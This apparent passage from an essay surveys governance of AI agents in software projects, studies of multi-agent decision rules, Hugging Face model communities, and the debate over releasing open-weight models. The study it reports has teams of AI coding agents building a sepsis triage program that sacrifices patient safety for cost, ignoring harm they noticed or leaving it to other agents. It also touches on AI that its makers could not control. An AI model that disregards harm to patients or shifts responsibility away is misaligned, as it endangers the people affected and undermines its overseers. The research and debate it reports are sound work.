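The evidence for the language is a proof of concept. Ait and colleagues implemented its grammar and engine and translated several projects' existing rules into the language, which shows that it can express real rules. The engine's repository also contains tests that replay pull requests from Kubernetes, which show that the engine can process realistic cases. No project has used the language for live decisions in a published trial, so nobody knows whether it speeds up decisions or whether contributors would accept a result when an agent cast the deciding vote.

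There is little sign of outside interest in the language, though the available figures are old. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects statistics on repositories, recorded no stars and no copies by other users, and Cabot had opened all seven reported issues. Since the site collected these figures, BESSER-PEARL's *A DSL to define and enforce governance policies* has gained a form for writing policies, one of the improvements the group had promised for less technical users.

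Ait and colleagues also plan to use SWE-bench, a set of real problems from GitHub projects, to test whether governance rules help teams of agents with harder programming work. They would measure how many tasks the agents complete and how well they follow the rules. Other plans include support for the hosting site GitLab and use by organisations outside software, such as charities.

Ait and Cabot's group has also worked on the order in which people and agents do their tasks. According to Modeling Languages, they extended BPMN, a standard notation for drawing business processes as flowcharts, with symbols for work that people and agents share. They presented the extension at a software engineering conference in 2025 and have released an editor for it. Such a flowchart could show when a project needs a decision, and the governance language sets out how to make it.

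### Experiments with decision rules among agents

Several groups have tested how teams of agents make decisions, without using Cabot's language. Kaesberg's master's thesis compared three methods on Llama 3, a now old family of models. Consensus worked better on knowledge questions, while voting, or letting one agent judge, worked better on logic problems. Results improved when each agent first wrote its own answer. Changing what the agents knew when they voted made little difference.

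*L-MAD* (2026) found a different pattern in legal reasoning. Consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, because the agents corrected one another. Voting did better with models of about 8 billion parameters, which tended to adopt the first or most popular answer even when it was wrong.

Both studies support letting a project choose its decision method, as the 2025 language does. They also suggest that agents should vote before seeing the other votes. This is hard to arrange on GitHub, where anyone who can see a pull request can read its earlier reviews. But the questions in these experiments had correct answers. Maintainers often disagree about what a project should become, and a method that finds the right answer to a legal problem may not settle such disagreements fairly.

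*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents that behave safely alone also do so in a team. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost $1,445 a patient on average. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

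The teams gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Much of the difference arose because agents kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as another agent's job.

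Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each piece of work before it counted as finished, as with a pull request. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not work reliably either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped on three models but had uneven results on the other two. Only combining a safety lead with a written safety document worked consistently.

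This experiment is some of the best evidence that explicit rules can improve how agents behave, although all five models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. It also shows a limit of voting. A project could use a leader-driven policy in the 2025 language to give a safety lead the final decision, but the language mainly describes who may decide. In the experiment, the lead also had a duty to check the whole program and the power to repair it, and a project would have to write both into the agent's instructions.

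### A manifest that gives agents no vote

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to contributions from agents, using an Agent Governance Manifest. This is a set of rules, kept in the project's repository, that sorts changes into risk zones and specifies the evidence required for each zone. An agent prepares the evidence, the human contributor confirms it, and a maintainer checks it and decides. A person is therefore responsible on each side of the review, and contributors take on some of the maintainers' work.

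Gao and colleagues first examined 50 GitHub repositories and found none with a project-wide arrangement of this kind, though many had instructions to help agents work with the code. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* reports that one format for such instructions, AGENTS.md, has spread to tens of thousands of repositories. Projects are evidently willing to write rules for agents when the format is simple.

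They then asked 15 people to review contributions with and without the manifest. The reviewers identified the exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest and 15 of 37 without it. They rated the support they had at 6.1 out of 7 with the manifest and 3.3 without it. In a separate test, 15 contributors used agents to prepare 45 evidence packages. All 45 recorded the main points correctly, and 41 also met the strict format.

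The test of the manifest goes further than the evidence for Cabot's language, because people used the manifest on realistic tasks. But it is easier to identify the risk level that a project's rules assign when the materials are organised around those rules. The test does not show that reviewers accepted better code or saved time over weeks of ordinary work.

A project could combine the two approaches by using the manifest's risk zones as scopes in the 2025 language, letting agents vote on low-risk changes such as documentation, and reserving security code for its maintainers. GitHub's setting for Copilot already allows a simple version of this by letting administrators choose which files Copilot may approve.

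## Open AI models: who governs them, and whether to release them

Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, is an open-weight language model. Anyone Meta approves can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, and run the model on their own machines. But Meta's staff decided how to train it, when to release it and on what terms. A developer can publish a model's weights without the training data or code, and can publish all three without giving outsiders any say in the project.

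Whether an AI model's parts are public is a separate question from who governs the project that makes it, and Cabot has worked on both. Cabot, Adem Ait and Cánovas Izquierdo studied how people use Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing AI models. A 2024 paper by Cabot and 24 co-authors argues for releasing AI models openly.

### Short-lived communities on Hugging Face

Hugging Face works much like GitHub. Each model, dataset or demo has a repository, where people can open discussions and propose changes. The site's API did not supply the history of changes to files. In *HFCommunity*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2024) describe a database that other researchers can download. It combines the site's data with each repository's own record of changes. They first presented the tool in 2023 and planned a new copy of the database every month.

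Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot then used it to study whether the site was a good source for research on AI projects, and concluded in *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* (2025) that it is. But their figures show that few repositories have anything like a community. In October 2023 the site held 636,072 public repositories, of which 381,240 were models.

| | All repositories | 100 most downloaded | 100 most liked |
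|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of contributors | 1.5 | 19 | 181 |
| Share with any discussion or pull request | 6.7% | 81% | 96% |

Most repositories were also active only briefly. Of the 252,152 that were at least six months old, about 86% had no more than one month of activity, and only 2% had more than a year.

These numbers probably exaggerate how many real projects people abandoned. More than 67,000 repositories contained only a configuration file. Some developers also work on GitHub and use Hugging Face only to publish the result, which would look like a single burst of activity there.

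Hugging Face also lacked some of the tools that a governed project needs. Ait and Cabot's group asked 24 developers and researchers to rate the features of code-hosting sites, and roles within a repository received the top rating of 5 out of 5. Hugging Face let organisations give their members different responsibilities, but it had no roles within a single repository. A project that wanted only a model's maintainers to vote could not have assigned them the role of maintainer in its repository.

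Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, found a similar pattern in later data. Of the 1.12 million models they collected up to December 2024, 8.5% had received a comment or a pull request. Those models apparently averaged two participants and 43 days of activity. Communities with more than 100 contributors declined more steeply than small ones, whereas popular software projects tend to last longer.

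People who use MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, gathered around each new release, often to sort out technical problems. They then moved on to another model on the same site. Choksi and colleagues call such communities nomadic.

They argue that this weakens governance. Members of a software project who dislike a decision can fork the project, continuing a copy of the code under new leadership, and that possibility gives its current leaders a reason to listen. But a model's users have usually moved on before anyone could organise a fork.

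The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They examined governance only in about ten of the most persistently active models, so they could not compare it with governance in models that people had dropped. Being able to switch models easily also gives users some power, so they need a vote less. Somebody who dislikes the terms of Llama 3 can try another model with little effort, while moving a website to a new programming framework can take as long as the team spent using the old one. But switching doesn't help people whose writing or code went into the training data.

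Geneformer, a model biologists use to analyse gene activity, did have a lasting community. Outsiders contributed substantial technical changes, and its maintainer answered questions about missing data and code. It was also the only model in the group that people could both reproduce and use without restriction. A single case can't show whether the community lasted because of the model's openness, its specialised field or its maintainer.

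### Who decides in a model project

Cabot's governance.md file starts from the pull request, which can do little to change a finished model. An outsider can correct the documentation, but no one can propose improvements to the weights line by line, as they can with code. A substantial change needs more training. Developers make most of the important decisions before release, when they choose the data, languages, safety tests and licence.

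Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects about how they made such decisions, and found five kinds of arrangement (*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025).

| Who runs the project | Example | Who has the main say |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company's staff |
| One research institute | AI Singapore | The institute, with partners under contract |
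| Several organisations | OpenGPT-X, with ten German partners | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI | A core group, with freedom for side projects |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience | Hugging Face, whose chief scientific officer had final authority |

Volunteers can do much of the work without taking part in the main decisions. The community around SpeakLeash, a foundation that makes the Bielik models, gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys on toxic content, but the founders decide how to train the models. EleutherAI lets contributors start their own projects, but its core team keeps control of two widely used software libraries because a careless change could disrupt thousands of users.

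BigScience gave its volunteers more of a role. More than 1,000 of them, organised in working groups, helped make the language model BLOOM. A developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that governing by committee took a lot of time and produced compromise more than agreement. This is one developer's opinion, but a training run commits a lot of computing power to one design, and a compromise between two camps may be worse than either camp's first choice.

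The interviews also suggest that written rules would fit datasets, tests and training software better than individual models. Much of the collaboration concerned these resources, which can outlast any one model. They have contributors, reviewers and a queue of proposed changes, so Cabot's four items apply to them almost unchanged. For the models themselves, it would make more sense to write rules for the organisation that trains one model after another.

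### The BigCode governance card

BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, published rules of roughly this kind. In May 2023 it released StarCoder, a language model that writes code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains how the project worked.

Participants needed a professional research background and time to commit. By May 2023 there were 675, from 62 countries. They could join any working group or start a new one with the steering committee's approval. Questions that members could not settle went to the head of the working group and, as a last resort, to the steering committee. One person from each of the two companies led that committee.

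The card clearly states who could take part and where disputes were finally settled, but it is less complete on the other items in Cabot's list. Its account of the project's structure gives no deadlines for decisions or voting rule, and doesn't explain how a volunteer could join the core team. The card appeared seven months after StarCoder, so it is partly a record of what the project had already done.

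Unlike most software projects, BigCode gave some control to people outside the project. Developers could check whether their code was in The Stack, BigCode's training dataset, and ask for its removal. The version used for StarCoder left out code whose authors had objected by February 2023. Anyone who downloads the dataset must agree to move to the most recent usable version, so later removals should reach other people's copies too. However, deleting a file from the dataset does not remove its influence from models already trained on it.

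The card also shows why forking a model project is hard. Hughes and colleagues report that training StarCoder's base version took 320,256 hours of graphics processor time. Members who disagreed with the steering committee could copy the data, but they would have needed similar computing power to train a rival model.

### Measuring how open a model is

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which Cabot co-wrote, deals mainly with the other question, what developers publish. It extends a shorter paper from a few weeks earlier, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI*. The longer paper includes a notice that not all its authors agree with every view in it, so its claims are not necessarily Cabot's own.

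Its openness scale grades each part of a model separately, including the training code, the training data, the weights and the safety tests. Grades run from C1 to C5 for code and from D1 to D5 for data, which includes the weights. Grade 1 means the developer has not published the part, and grade 5 means anyone may use it freely. The grades in between depend mostly on the licence, which earns one point for each of five permissions it gives. The licence for Llama 2 and 3 earns three points, as does C4AI, a licence from the AI company Cohere.

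| Permission | Llama 2 and 3 | C4AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use it for research | Yes | Yes |
| Use it for any commercial purpose | Yes, up to 700 million monthly users | No |
| Modify it as desired | No | Yes |
| Hold copyright in derived work | Yes | Yes |
| Release derived work under another licence | No | No |
| Score | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A score of 2 or 3 counts as "moderately restrictive" and gives a grade of C3 or D3. The Llama licence should arguably get only two points, because the largest companies need separate permission for commercial use, but its grade would stay the same. Licences with equal scores can also differ in what matters most to a particular user. The Llama 3 and C4AI licences have the same score, but a small business could build a product on Llama 3 and not on a C4AI model.

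Eiras and colleagues applied the scale to 45 language models released between 2019 and 2024. Developers published the weights and the code for running the model about as often as they withheld them. They seldom published the data for the later stages of training, or the code and data for safety tests. The researchers chose the models mainly for their influence, so the results describe prominent models, not the hundreds of thousands of small ones on Hugging Face. Documentation on Hugging Face was also poor. Choksi and colleagues cite a study in which developers named the training datasets for 14% of models and stated a licence for 31%.

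The paper's comparison of performance is now out of date. In 2024 the models with the most published parts, such as Pythia and T5, ranked lowest in a popular test in which people compare two models' answers. They were also older and smaller than the leaders, so openness was not necessarily the reason. Since then, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released much stronger models, and OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones.

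### The case for release

The paper's central claim is that the benefits of open models outweigh their risks. Researchers can inspect an open model and repeat one another's experiments. Companies can adapt it and keep their data in-house, and speakers of a neglected language can train it further without waiting for the developer. Open training data would also help settle copyright disputes.

On the other side, the paper counts only the additional risk compared with keeping a model closed. Closed models have fewer safety problems on average, but users can still trick them into giving harmful answers, and their weights can leak. One of the most persistently active models in Choksi's study was a leaked model from the French company Mistral. For biological or nuclear weapons, the paper argues, the hard part is obtaining materials and equipment, which an open model does not supply.

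The paper therefore concludes that governments should regulate the misuse of AI models but should not restrict the development of open ones. It argues that developers should not be liable for what others do with a model unless they designed it to encourage misuse or had reason to think that the model or its training data was illegal. It also recommends keeping safety tests and documentation voluntary, because legal uncertainty could suppress open development. The paper makes one exception to openness, advising developers of specialised biological engineering tools to limit access where possible.

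The long-term argument concerns AI that performs well across most mental work. The paper argues that if its makers cannot control such a system, they could not contain it either, so keeping the weights private would hardly matter. Open models could help before then by letting more people work on control and notice failures early. If the makers can control the system, the danger is that one company or government gains unprecedented power. Widely available models would let regulators, companies and consumers keep one another in check. The paper calls this discussion "highly speculative" but concludes that open models are key to avoiding a catastrophe.

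It also concedes that a developer cannot recall an open model or force anyone to update it, so a flaw discovered after release remains in every copy. It further concedes that open models are "currently undemocratic", because the companies that make them have already chosen the data and the approach that everyone else builds on. As a remedy, the paper proposes involving more of the public in designing models, an idea close to Cabot's work on governance.

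### Objections to the case

Unless it states otherwise, the paper uses "open source" to mean that everything is available, including the weights and datasets. But developers rarely publish the training data, which is needed for some of the promised benefits, such as checking for copyrighted text or tracing a bias to its source. The weights alone are usually enough for misuse. The open-weight models that companies typically release therefore carry most of the risk of fully open models but only some of the benefits, so the paper's argument is weaker for them.

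The paper's risk assessment is also dated. It expressed doubt that AI could discover new security flaws in software and found no evidence that it had. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found ("Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes"). The paper did warn that progress could change its judgement on security. It also limited its short-term argument to models without a dramatic jump in ability, a condition much harder to apply to the models of 2026.

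The paper predicted that attackers would lose interest in old open models as better closed ones appeared under closer supervision. But now that the gap between open and closed models is narrower, an attacker may well prefer an open model that is a few months behind if nobody is watching how they use it. The narrower gap also limits what withholding weights can achieve, since a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon appear in an open one. Withholding them may still be worthwhile if it gives defenders those few months to repair their systems.

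Laws against misuse have a similar weakness. They can deter people who expect to be caught, but someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. These laws also usually apply after the harm has occurred. That may be acceptable for fraud, where a court can order compensation, but it is much less acceptable for an attack that kills many people.

The balance-of-power argument assumes that free access gives different groups roughly comparable power, but large companies would still have far more computing power to run the same model. Defence may also be harder than attack in some fields, in which case giving everyone the same system would not keep everyone safe. The paper's worry about concentrated control is still serious, and keeping all advanced models closed would concentrate control further.

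Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes deciding case by case whether to release a model, with developers opening it only when credible evidence shows they can reduce its risks. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* describes similar "hybrid" approaches, such as giving different users different levels of access. The Centre disagrees mainly over the burden of proof with Eiras and colleagues. They would let developers release a model unless there is a strong reason against it, while the Centre would require developers to show first that release is safe.

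The Centre's position is stronger for the most capable models because a mistaken release is permanent, while a developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it later. For small or older models, whose abilities are already widely available, the same requirement would burden developers for little gain in safety. In a company-led project, the company that wants to release the model is usually also the one judging the evidence. Eiras and colleagues thanked Meta, which had released the Llama models, for travel grants and logistical help. That support is a reason to want people with less at stake to judge the evidence, though it does not refute their argument.

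Cabot's approach to governance could help with this decision, though it can do little for a finished model. Before training begins, a project could publish who will decide on release, which safety results they must see, and whether anyone outside the project can object. The paper already advises developers to consult affected communities at that stage but leaves them free to ignore the advice.
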